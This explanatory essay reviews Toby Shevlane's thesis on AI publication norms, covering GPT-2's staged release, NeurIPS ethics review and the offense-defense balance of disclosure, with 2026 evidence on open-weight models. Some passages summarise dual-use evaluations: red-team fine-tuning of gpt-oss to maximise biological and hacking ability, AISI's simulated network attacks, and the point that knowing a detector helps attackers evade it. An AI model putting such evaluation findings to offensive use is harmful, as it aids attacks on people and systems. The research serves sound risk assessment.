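# Toby Shevlane's "The Artefacts of Intelligence": how AI researchers spread capabilities, and whether that can be governed

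## What the thesis asks and how AI research is shared

Toby Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* (2023) is a doctoral thesis about how artificial intelligence (AI) researchers share their work, and about attempts to change how they share it because the work might do harm. Shevlane wrote it in the Faculty of Law at the University of Oxford, supervised by Bettina Lange. It covers three such attempts, made between 2019 and 2021. OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, released its language model GPT-2 in stages, starting with smaller versions. It then offered the successor, GPT-3, only through an interface to its own computers. NeurIPS, the most prestigious AI conference, began to review papers on ethical grounds.

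*The Artefacts of Intelligence* is mainly descriptive. Shevlane asks how risk becomes a feature of the rules under which researchers share what they make. His main subject is how the three attempts worked, and his secondary one is whether anyone can govern the field in its present form. He takes the researchers' worries about AI as the motive for the attempts and does not try to establish whether those worries are sound. He also does not settle who ought to do the governing. He offers some thoughts on how AI ought to be developed only in the concluding chapter, where he says he has no confident answer.

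### Papers, code, data and weights

In a typical AI project, researchers train a model by a familiar method with one thing changed, test it on standard tasks, and compare the results with those of similar models. The paper, usually about eight pages long, describes the change and reports the scores. The code is the instructions the computer followed, including those for training the model. The data are the examples, such as text or labelled images, from which the model learned. The weights, which training produces, are a very long list of numbers that each set the strength of one connection in the model's neural network.

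Someone who has a model's code and data must still repeat the training, which for a large model can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars or far more. Having the weights and the short file that defines the model's structure lets them run, copy or alter the model without repeating the training.

The weights serve as scientific evidence, because other researchers can use them to check that the model performs as the paper claims. Shevlane compares the way researchers release such models to the way a biologist might share photos of a new species of beetle. But unlike the photos, the weights are also a working tool, and a stranger can build a model that recognises faces into a surveillance system.

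### Who may do what with knowledge

Shevlane describes the rules of sharing using the term "knowledge-control regime", which he borrows from Stephen Hilgartner's study of the Human Genome Project. Such a regime allots entitlements and burdens over a piece of knowledge. In therapy, for example, the patient has a right to confidentiality, so the therapist has a duty to maintain it. But the patient is free to repeat the conversation to anyone, and the therapist has no right to prevent this. A regime may rest on law, professional habit or both. It can also exist to spread knowledge, as a Creative Commons licence does.

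The central regime in AI is the conference paper. Authors submit to one of the large general conferences (NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR), other researchers judge the submission on its scientific merit, and the conference publishes what it accepts. After that, nobody owns the ideas. The authors can demand a citation from researchers who use them, but can't control how they are applied unless they use another regime, such as a patent, which few do. Researchers still have strong reasons to take part. Employers ask for papers at these conferences in job advertisements, laboratories consider publications when deciding promotions, and researchers plan their working year around the submission deadlines.

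The norms for sharing anything besides the paper are looser. Researchers upload their code to public sites such as GitHub, and reviewers look favourably on a link to it. Colleagues generally also expect them to release any new dataset, and the model's weights if training would be too expensive for others to repeat. Some researchers don't comply; Google's, for example, have used an in-house collection of labelled images without releasing it. Risks to society had no particular role in either the conference system or these looser norms.

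### The evidence and its limits

Shevlane conducted 42 interviews with 37 people between 2019 and 2021, most of them about an hour long. Some of these people had designed or run the new arrangements, and others were researchers who had to live with them. He met some at conferences and wrote to many more in bulk, taking the addresses from published papers. He also collected thousands of tweets by AI researchers, read company blogs, job advertisements, technical documentation and forum discussions, and sorted all of it by theme. For the NeurIPS chapter he interviewed one of the 2020 organisers and made notes on 14 papers and their ethics reviews. (He dates the interviews for that chapter to 2021 and 2022, which does not quite fit the dates he gives for the whole set.)

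Most of the researchers Shevlane emailed never replied, and he thinks those who did were probably more interested than their colleagues in AI risk or publication questions. A few declined because they preferred to focus on their research. Some who agreed seemed to see him almost as a journalist, and so defended the existing system. Most appear under pseudonyms, so outsiders cannot easily check the quotations. The interviews are therefore good evidence of which arguments circulated, but not a reliable guide to how many researchers held them. The thesis also covers a single field, during years when governments stayed out of its publication decisions, and Shevlane does not claim that his findings apply to other sciences.

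Shevlane declares a conflict of interest. On 25 April 2022 he joined DeepMind, an AI laboratory whose parent company, Alphabet, also owns Google. Both have commercial interests in the technologies he discusses. Two of his interviewees came from DeepMind and two from elsewhere in Alphabet. He had finished the draft before he joined, but made additions afterwards in response to comments from his examiners and supervisor. The conflict probably matters most for the concluding chapter, where he suggests that AI research might be easier to govern if it moved closer to industry. It matters less for his discussion of NeurIPS, where much of the record is public.

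### Ethics review at NeurIPS

The changes at NeurIPS began after a few papers at the 2019 conference drew public criticism, including one that generated a picture of a speaker's face from a voice recording. The outgoing organisers told their successors that somebody had to deal with the problem. Brent Hecht and colleagues had already proposed an approach in 2018. They argued that computing researchers wrote about the benefits of their work and left out the harms, and that peer review could be used to change this because papers have to pass it.

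For 2020 the organisers asked every author to add a "broader impact statement" on how the work might affect society, though those with very theoretical papers could write that it did not apply. Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. If the flagged paper was likely to be accepted on technical grounds, people with relevant expertise then advised on it. By Shevlane's count, thirteen papers received an ethics review, and the conference rejected four of them. It accepted about 1,900 papers that year.

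Around 90% of papers gave a statement, on average about seven sentences long. Many researchers disliked the exercise. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one said in a survey that Shevlane quotes. Others complained of the extra work or felt unqualified, although some respondents valued being made to think. A more serious objection was that no author could trace the effects of some research in a paragraph. Backpropagation, the method by which neural networks adjust their weights, goes back to a 1986 paper and is now used in every application of deep learning. An academic whom Shevlane calls Khal said that authors want their papers accepted, so they avoid anything a reviewer might dispute and keep to safe subjects such as climate change.

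In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist that asked authors whether they had discussed possible negative effects. NeurIPS said authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility; Shevlane describes the requirement as "watered down". Ethics review, however, grew. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers recruited 105 ethics reviewers and that technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The chairs rejected one paper and accepted eight on condition that their authors made changes, which all eight groups did.

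NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist and asks authors to consider negative effects, but it does not require a section on broader impacts. Ethics reviewers comment on flagged papers but cannot reject them, though the program chairs can in extreme cases.

### Does control come before risk?

Shevlane argues that people in AI research generally started from what they could practically control and then treated that as where the risk lay, rather than identifying a danger first and then looking for a way to control it.

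The NeurIPS organisers could act only on the paper. They could reject it, but rejection is harsh, and researchers would have revolted if the conference had turned away half its papers on ethical grounds. So, on Shevlane's account, the review settled on faults that authors could repair, mostly in wording or research procedure. One 2021 paper showed how to identify people from the way they play chess. The chairs wanted more discussion of what such methods might do in other domains, and the paper was accepted after the authors added a section presenting chess as a benign place to study the risk. Another paper introduced brain recordings for training systems that estimate a person's mental workload. The ethics review concentrated on data protection rather than the possible effects of brain-scanning headbands becoming widespread. The 2020 conference gave a Best Paper award to the GPT-3 paper,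 which OpenAI had held back for months because some of its staff feared it would speed up progress in AI.

These examples fit the claim well. Hecht and colleagues started from threats to democracy and employment, and the outcome was a set of revised paragraphs. Later years look similar, and a procedure of this kind can only treat a small share of papers as a problem. NeurIPS (2022) confirmed ethical issues in 31 submissions, only four of them severe, and its ethics reviewers often recommended better documentation of datasets. NeurIPS (2023) counted 502 flagged papers, 3.77% of submissions.

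Other parts of the record fit less well. The complaints of 2019 came before the organisers had any ethics procedure, so in that case people saw a harm first and built the control afterwards. In 2021, according to Bengio and colleagues, reviewers flagged 52 papers for inappropriate applications and impact, the most common concern, and 51 for privacy and security. Technical reviewers evidently did think about how research might be used. The focus seems to have narrowed later, when somebody had to choose a remedy. Even then, ethics reviewers sometimes asked for more than changes in wording, including new experiments, a different dataset or limits on the distribution of code and data.

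Of the 105 ethics reviewers, 92 had expertise in discrimination, bias or fairness, so the panel might have neglected the spread of dangerous capabilities however much power it had. Shevlane suspects instead that the procedure's weakness shaped the panel, because people worried about powerful AI lost interest once they saw how little the procedure could do. The evidence does not show which explanation is right. The flagging was also too inconsistent to reflect a settled idea of risk. When two independent committees each handled the same 882 papers, one flagged 23 and the other 22, and only three papers were on both lists.

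Shevlane's own historical comparison suggests that what an institution can control also depends partly on what its members will accept. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard and others arranged for the *Physical Review* to register papers on nuclear fission but delay their publication. The scheme failed when a French team published the key result elsewhere, but it shows that researchers can use a publication system to hold back dangerous knowledge if enough of them are willing. The current NeurIPS code of ethics moves slightly in Szilard's direction by asking authors to release models with a high risk of misuse under safeguards that allow controlled use. The same list of measures also encourages authors to make code and weights accessible for outside scrutiny.

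The claim is therefore safer as one about institutions than as one about beliefs. An AI safety researcher told Shevlane that humanity, if fully coordinated, ought to slow AI research down significantly, but no conference or laboratory had the means to do that. Even when people believe in a risk, they cannot easily get it considered under an institution's procedures if nobody can control it. The three attempts gave the people in charge different decisions to make, and different risks became prominent in each.

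| Attempt | What it governed | What the people in charge could decide | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release of GPT-2 | The weights, as information that anyone could copy once it was online | When to release each larger version | Misuse, such as floods of fake text |
| GPT-3 interface | The model, as a technology that people use at arm's length | Which applications to allow | Misuse in particular applications |
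| NeurIPS ethics review | Papers, as contributions to public discussion | Which revisions to request and, rarely, which papers to reject | Unreflective or prejudicial writing, and poor research ethics |

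## The theoretical argument: does publishing research help attackers or defenders?

Before he finished the thesis, Shevlane wrote a short theoretical paper with Allan Dafoe, who worked on the politics of AI at Oxford. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when publishing research that people could misuse increases harm and when it reduces it. The question is difficult because the same publication can teach a criminal how to carry out an attack and an engineer how to stop it. Shevlane and Dafoe take the term "offense-defense balance" from international relations, where scholars use it to compare how easy it is to attack and to defend, and apply it to a piece of knowledge.

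They consider only deliberate misuse and only the effects on security. They leave out the ordinary benefits of open science, such as economic growth, and wider harms such as unemployment. So it might still be right to publish a result that would harm security.

### The factors

The paper's first factor for attackers is "counterfactual possession", meaning whether they would get the knowledge without the publication. They might discover it independently or learn it from one another. Another research group might also be about to publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to disregard this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to take. Otherwise any laboratory that expects a rival to publish next month can justify publishing today. But if the rival publishes anyway, a laboratory that follows this advice will have delayed the knowledge's release by only a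 month.

"Absorption and application capacity" is about whether attackers can use published research. They have to notice and understand it, and they may need money, equipment or further knowledge to apply it. Defensive knowledge can also help them, since learning how a detector works may show them how to evade it.

Publication therefore matters most to people who could apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Code is most useful to less capable groups, because more capable ones could rebuild it from the paper. Weights are most useful to people who cannot afford to train the model themselves.

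Possession and capacity matter for defenders too. A warning is redundant if they already know about the danger, and a company such as Facebook, which employs many AI researchers, may well have made the discovery itself. The paper adds three factors that concern only defence:

- **Resources for solution-finding:** how many more people would work on the problem after publication.
- **Availability of effective solutions:** whether a small change removes the weakness, whether anyone can detect the attack, and whether it would overwhelm any defence.
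- **Difficulty or cost of propagating the solution:** whether one organisation can fix the problem for everybody, or millions of people each have to act.

The greater the potential harm, the more all of this matters. Shevlane and Dafoe also want researchers to compare several forms of disclosure, varying what they share, with whom and when. (Shevlane's later idea of structured access, in which people use a model without receiving its weights, is one such form.)

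### The analogy with software flaws

OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the computer security term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security, but to argue for openness.

Rowan Zellers, whose team built the fake-news generator Grover, argued that malicious actors could easily build their own model, that defenders need to know about an attack to prepare for it, and that secrecy is poor protection. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI because he thought such models were not dangerous. He later accepted that they were, and took this as a reason for more openness, because researchers need the tools to expose misuse and guard against it. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, rebuilt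 GPT-2 and released their version to show that withholding the model was futile. Gokaslan noted that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI waited several months.

These are good arguments about software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves.

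Shevlane and Dafoe reply that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social life, which nobody can patch. In 2019 criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which people have good reason to keep. Warning the public about fake text may also lead readers to stop trusting true text. Detectors help less than they seem to, because attackers can train a model to evade them, and detecting fake voices might require monitoring everyone's calls.

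Shevlane and Dafoe respond to the claim that attackers can build the model anyway by saying researchers should think about all the likely wrongdoers, not just the most capable. A government may employ people who can reproduce a language model, but most fraudsters don't. This reply is weaker than the point about patching, because if two students can rebuild a model within months, other people can too, and a single upload would make it available to the fraudsters.

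The paper tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security.

### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the answer can change. Suppose 200 people want to misuse a research result, which is either a software flaw or a tool that writes convincing false text. Half of them are able to apply it, and each of those who has it attempts one attack.

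| Factor | Software flaw | False-text tool |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers able to apply the result | 100 | 100 |
| Number of these who would have it anyway | 60 | 60 |
| Attacks that defenders would stop without publication | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that defenders can use the publication and put enough people to work on it | 90% | 90% |
| Attacks that the solution stops where people adopt it | 100% | 40% |
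| Targets that adopt the solution | 90% | 50% |
| **Successful attacks without publication** | **54** | **54** |
| **Successful attacks with publication** | **19** | **82** |

Without publication, 60 attackers have the result and defenders stop a tenth of them, so 54 attacks succeed. With publication, all 100 attackers have it. For the software flaw, defenders then stop 0.9 × 1.0 × 0.9 = 81% of attacks, and 19 succeed. For the false-text tool, they stop only 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 18%, and 82 succeed. Publication therefore reduces successful attacks by 35 for the software flaw and increases them by 28 for the false-text tool, although the attackers are identical in both cases.

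The same table can also favour publication. If 95 of the 100 attackers would have built the text tool anyway, about 86 attacks succeed without publication, slightly more than the 82 with it. The break-even point is about 91 attackers. The dispute between Gokaslan and OpenAI was largely about how many attackers would build the tool without publication, and Shevlane and Dafoe offer no way to measure that.

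The main limit of their framework is that it lists factors without weights or measurements, so two careful people can fill in the table differently and reach opposite answers. They also advise researchers to judge a whole line of research instead of one paper, because later work removes early weaknesses. For example, some people thought GPT-2 was harmless because its text was hard to steer, but newer models soon fixed that. The advice is sensible, but it makes the factors even harder to estimate.

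### Nuclear physics, bird flu and the state

Knowledge about nuclear weapons strongly favours attack. Shevlane and Dafoe imagine someone publishing uranium enrichment methods in the 1960s. India and Pakistan would have become more able to destroy each other's cities but no better able to protect their own, because knowing how to design a centrifuge does not help a country build bunkers. The US government had taken control of nuclear research early on, through the Manhattan Project, and imposed strict secrecy.

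The case of H5N1 bird flu was more evenly balanced. In 2011 two groups of virologists wrote papers on how to make the virus spread more easily between mammals. Some scientists wanted them published so that others would know which mutations to look for in the wild, while others feared bioterrorism. An expert board advising the US government recommended against publication, and the government agreed. The board later accepted revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012.

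Governments have taken some part in decisions about whether to publish software. In 1988, the Morris worm, a program written by a graduate student, disrupted the early internet. Researchers at Berkeley recovered its code, and the US Department of Defense reportedly encouraged them not to publish it.

Shevlane observes that the state had a role in publication decisions in all of these fields, but not in AI during the years he studied. He thinks this may be because he was looking at an early stage. He also notes that the virologists knew what the danger was and argued over whether to publish, whereas AI researchers did not agree on what the danger was.

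### What open models add for attackers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has now made some of the missing measurements by testing how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two tests from mid-2026. In one, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from novice to expert level. In the other, models had ten attempts each at a simulated attack on a company network, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

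On the short tasks, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier. It got as far on the simulated network as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Safeguards did little to hinder the tests. A run on the network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with the closed models that performed similarly. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so success on them does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

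In the paper's terms, AISI measured counterfactual possession as a delay. If a developer keeps a model's weights private, the public goes without that level of hacking ability for perhaps half a year, until somebody else releases a similar model. Defenders can use that time, but they have to work quickly.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the resulting model might add slightly to the biological abilities of existing open models, and that it was less capable overall than OpenAI's closed model o3. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. The test is demanding, but comparing a release with models already available is the kind of reasoning that Shevlane and Dafoe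 advise against. If every developer compares its release with the last one, each seems to add little, even if together they add a lot.

Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested what people can do with a model, which none of the evidence above shows. In their randomised trial for the research institute RAND, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, half of the 157 participants had AI tools. The tools mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether participants completed a whole attack, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks. The models were closed ones from 2025, and half of the people using them had requests refused, so the trial may understate how much a newer open model would help.

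The effect looks larger in biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, though the tasks were done on a computer, not in a laboratory. The result still exposes a gap in the 2020 framework, which treats the ability to apply research mainly as something attackers already have or lack. A released model can increase that ability and so make older publications more dangerous too.

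### The cryptography results of late 2026

In November and December 2026, AI companies published some discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret, and withheld others.

The published results concern lattice cryptography, the basis of new US standards meant to resist future quantum computers. An internal version of Claude, the model made by the AI company Anthropic, found the results. On 16 November Anthropic shared them with several outside cryptographers, and it also informed the US government. On 30 November it released four papers with computer-checked proofs. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new quantum attack and the other three support the security of lattice systems.

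The outside cryptographers had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). According to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), breaking even the weakest versions of the standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer, which is infeasible. The group expects the attack to improve, and advises organisations to choose the highest security level they can and to combine systems that rest on different mathematics. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said it remained confident in its standards.

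The framework supports publication here because no attacker can apply the result today, while defenders learn which designs to trust less and have time to adjust.

The withheld results are harder to judge. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said the two companies had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that currently protects the internet. The companies reported their findings to the government, restricted access to them and are not publishing their methods. US agencies announced on 2 December that such discoveries existed and posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but did not say which systems were affected.

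The new standards do not share these weaknesses, so the problem is getting them adopted. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that US government agencies have until 2035 to finish switching, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to switch their own systems but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

Shevlane and Dafoe discuss a similar case from 2003, when a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks. They say digital systems are usually easier to fix than social ones. Cryptography is an exception because it is built into so many other systems.

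The companies and the government have warned people about the attack without describing it. Organisations can act on this warning, since they can replace old cryptography without knowing how to break it. The security researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects that people are left to guess which systems are weak, and that a panicked replacement could take down important services. He is probably right that the government should name the affected systems soon. Replacement will take years, and two companies found weaknesses separately, so others may well do the same, but this doesn't justify publishing the attacks.

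The state now takes part in these decisions. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report that relies on two unnamed sources, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI research on cryptography at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA). The agency is also considering security clearances for such work and a right to see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules. The NSA is both an attacker and a defender, since it breaks codes and protects American systems, so it may want to keep secret a weakness that the public needs fixed.

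## Interview evidence: the staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and the model could continue almost any opening passage. When researchers gave it two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a news story featuring a biologist named Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz. GPT-2 wrote more coherently than earlier models, though it often took several tries to get a good result. OpenAI published its paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the larger versions because people might use them to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale.

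### Why OpenAI held the model back

Shevlane interviewed a senior member of OpenAI whom he calls Cameron. Cameron recalls that during 2018 staff wondered whether they had built "deep fakes for text", and that people told him not to release the model before the American midterm elections that November. That winter he generated fake news about Theresa May and Brexit while sitting in an airport, and sent samples to colleagues, who were alarmed by them.

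Besides worrying about misuse, OpenAI staff wanted to set a precedent while the stakes were low. Cameron argued that if researchers did not start changing their publication norms now, they would not be ready in five years, when it would matter much more. In January 2019, a blog post by Google researchers about a related method had listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. Cameron and his colleagues expected Google to release such models in the normal way, so they were in a hurry to shape the discussion first.

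The staged release of GPT-2 was therefore partly a rehearsal, which makes it harder to judge. Evidence that the model was harmless would count against the warning, but the release could still have been useful practice.

### The schedule and the feedback loop

At first OpenAI said only that it would discuss its decision again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it released a second version. The table lists OpenAI's releases alongside similar models that other groups were building. Sizes are in parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights.

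| 2019 | OpenAI releases | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | |
| May | 355 million | Grover's authors release small versions and their training code |
| June | | Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, announces a copy of the largest GPT-2 |
| August | 774 million | Two students at Brown University release a 1.5 billion copy |
| September | | Salesforce releases CTRL (1.6 billion); Grover's authors release their largest version |
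| November | 1.5 billion | |

(OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

OpenAI planned to release one version of GPT-2, watch what people did with it, and use the findings to decide about the next. Shevlane reads this as an attempt to escape the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote about controlling technology in 1980. The dilemma is that people learn how a technology affects society only once it has spread, when it is hard to change. OpenAI hoped to learn faster and slow the model's spread.

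Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe what OpenAI learned by monitoring online forums with a history of spreading disinformation, working with outside researchers and building a detector. On the forums, its staff found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical understanding, and this talk had declined by mid-May. Four outside institutions studied the model under agreements with OpenAI. Researchers at Cornell University showed people fake news stories chosen from the best of the model's attempts. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two larger versions about 75% of the time, similar to real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up without hand-picking also found that the last increase in size made less difference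 than the one before. OpenAI's detector recognised the largest model's text about 95% of the time.

These findings gave OpenAI some reason to release the last version, but the loop would largely miss states and other skilled, well-funded groups, which do not plan on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues thought these groups were the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2. Observed use was also not the only influence on the schedule. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to the final release.

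### The identification problem

To stage a release, a laboratory must first identify which of its model's abilities are both risky and new. Shevlane calls this the identification problem, and he thinks the way researchers publish makes it worse. The first and last authors of a paper get most of the credit, so fifty people who spent three years on one big project would gain little from it. Researchers write many small papers instead, and no single one looks like the point at which the field became dangerous. One researcher tweeted "So it's dangerous now" about GPT-2, which had beaten the previous best score on one standard test by 0.8 points.

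The need to point to something new also narrowed the discussion. OpenAI focused on text generation because GPT-2 was clearly ahead there. A government could also use language models to scan its citizens' messages, but existing models such as Google's BERT were already about as good at that sort of task, so withholding GPT-2 would have made little difference.

Calling a model dangerous also implies that it is impressive, and university researchers already resented companies for marketing their papers too well. Many took OpenAI's warning as a boast, especially because the company had briefed journalists before other scientists. They might have believed the same warning more readily from an outside tester with nothing to sell.

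### The replications

Zellers and his colleagues built Grover in about two months. They trained it on news articles, and readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. A user could steer it by supplying a headline and a web address. The team initially held back the largest version, as OpenAI had done, but sent it to researchers who asked. Zellers vetted them by searching for their names on Google.

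Leahy spent hundreds of hours of his university vacation copying GPT-2, with about $43,000 of computing from Google. He distrusted OpenAI's motives, and the secrecy made the project more attractive to him. He then announced that he would release his model unless someone changed his mind. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, called him and described how Russia had used disinformation, which moved Leahy a little. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, persuaded him. The researcher thought that releasing GPT-2 would do little direct harm, but that laboratories would one day need time to make far more powerful systems safe, and that staged release helped to set a norm of caution before then. Leahy agreed at once. He thought that researchers who held work back were usually mocked for it, and he did not want to become famous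 as the first person to break a better norm. His model turned out to be much weaker than the original, so withholding it made little difference to the world.

Gokaslan and Cohen, the Brown students, did release theirs. Their project used about $500,000 of free computing from Google, but Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of it was wasted, because they trained ten models and the first was the best. He thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000. Salesforce then released CTRL, which users could steer more easily than GPT-2, for example towards the style of a forum about conspiracy theories.

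All four projects ran on Google's cloud computing service. Programmers have to tailor the code for a large model to a particular kind of chip, and Google wanted researchers to write code for its chips so that anyone building on the work would use them too. According to Gokaslan, the team that supplied the computing was happy to help but asked the students to release their model quietly, because it did not want headlines about Google handing out "dangerous compute". Google's rival NVIDIA had a similar interest and published code for training an even larger model on its own chips, but it did not release the weights.

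Other companies respected OpenAI's schedule. Hugging Face, which usually published its work openly, thought it unfair to release a large model first after borrowing so much from GPT-2. The Israeli company AI21 thought the risk was exaggerated but followed the schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. In early 2020 Google withheld a chatbot and Microsoft withheld a language model with 17 billion parameters. Google publicly cited safety and bias, while Cameron said that Microsoft was worried about the risks of generated text. Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers on these two projects, so the evidence about their motives is limited.

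### A partial success

Shevlane estimates that a malicious person had to wait about four to seven months to download a model similar to the largest GPT-2. The range seems to depend on whether one counts Grover, whose largest version was available by email after almost four months to anyone with a plausible name, or CTRL, which was online after seven. He calls the staged release a partial success because OpenAI gained some time and several capable groups held back, but others knowingly undercut it. By the time OpenAI released its largest model, withholding it no longer achieved much.

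Nobody knows whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI saw almost no misuse of the versions people already had, which may mean that the larger ones were safe or that misuse went undetected. Later staged releases were not always as orderly. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on hosted computers, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

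### The case for giving researchers access

Many AI researchers objected that OpenAI had made them wait as long as everyone else for access. A model like GPT-2 has more abilities and faults than its makers can describe in one paper, and outsiders usually find the rest by experimenting. Zellers thought researchers also needed the model to build defences. "I think the biggest danger is not releasing it," he told Shevlane.

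Shevlane asked Zellers to imagine releasing 1,000 machine guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests to the public, and to explain why that would make the world more dangerous when releasing Grover with its detector would make it safer. Zellers agreed that he would not give everyone machine guns, but said he would give them to researchers. If every other person already had one, he said, the world would need fundamental research into better defences. Shevlane answers in the thesis that this assumes the gun's inner workings suggest a defence, which will not always be true. Zellers also conceded a good deal, since his reply supports access for researchers, not release to the public.

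Still, the critics were right that OpenAI offered too little. Zellers's group applied for access but got only a demonstration of a smaller version, with no way to change how it chose its words, so they built their own model. The Brown students also wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get it. OpenAI's restrictions thus helped to produce the copies that undermined them. Shevlane accepts this and thinks better access for researchers would have strengthened the staged release. OpenAI was cautious because each extra copy of the weights increased the risk of a leak. It also doubted that computer scientists could answer every question that mattered. One of its policy staff said that nobody in the AI community had a clue how someone might use such a model to topple a government in East Africa.

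Shevlane traces these complaints to four views of science and society that conflict with staged release. Some researchers think that scientists produce knowledge and that knowledge does good; one senior researcher could not imagine a model that would be harmful on balance. Others think that society decides what a technology does and that researchers are powerless, so governments should deal with misuse; one professor pointed out that people can stab each other with pens. A third group sees the public as a threat to science, because fear or disappointed hope could end its funding, and wants researchers to play down the pace of progress. Salesforce offered a fourth view, in which society helps to make the release decision. It said it had consulted experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, who drew on values "from across society". But the Partnership's staff supplied a list of questions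 and did not recommend releasing CTRL, and Salesforce kept its answers confidential.

### Why the field resists governance

Shevlane explains the episode with a comparison from the political scientist James Scott, who argued that the hill peoples of Southeast Asia chose crops that helped them avoid the state. Tax collectors can easily see and seize rice, which grows above ground and ripens at a known time, but sweet potatoes stay hidden in the soil. Like rice, AI conferences at first seem easy to monitor and control, because authors sign their papers, the dates are fixed, and reviewers check every paper.

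But important capabilities develop over thousands of short papers, so a group that wants to copy a new model can find most of the methods already published. The people who could copy it are also widely scattered. One large conference in 2020 accepted over 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations, most of which have no obligations to each other, and a university can rarely order its staff not to publish. Openness also lets researchers avoid awkward questions. They can give away a face recognition system without ever learning who uses it, but they would have to choose their customers if they sold it.

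This leads Shevlane to ask whether academic science is the right setting for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. If researchers approach AGI one paper at a time, whoever gets there first will have rivals only one paper behind, who need not follow its precautions. He tentatively suggests that the field could organise around products instead. Companies would keep their methods secret and sell access to their models, governments would set safety standards, and academics would concentrate on understanding the models.

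The GPT-2 story supports Shevlane's diagnosis better than his remedy. The field was certainly scattered and its methods were public. But Google, for commercial reasons, supplied the computing power for all four replications, and another company, Salesforce, released CTRL. Companies can restrain their employees more easily than universities can, but they do so only when it serves their interests.

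Managers who can stop a dangerous release can also stop a paper that embarrasses the company. In 2020 Google's internal reviewers asked Timnit Gebru, a Google researcher, to hold off publishing a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper fell short of its academic standards, but many people suspected that it wanted to suppress the subject. Shevlane writes that Gebru resigned over the dispute, though she says Google fired her. Shevlane thinks this kind of internal review also helped companies hold back risky models in 2019 and 2020.

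### What laboratories publish now

Leading companies have since moved some way towards the secrecy that Shevlane imagined, mostly for competitive reasons. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on Google DeepMind, which Shevlane had joined. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, seven current and former DeepMind scientists described tougher vetting of papers, and some said the company was most reluctant to share ideas that competitors could use. TipRanks' *Google’s DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition* reports that the new rules included a six-month delay for some papers. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind also held back work showing weaknesses in Google's own models and in OpenAI's. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind replied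 that it still shares a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

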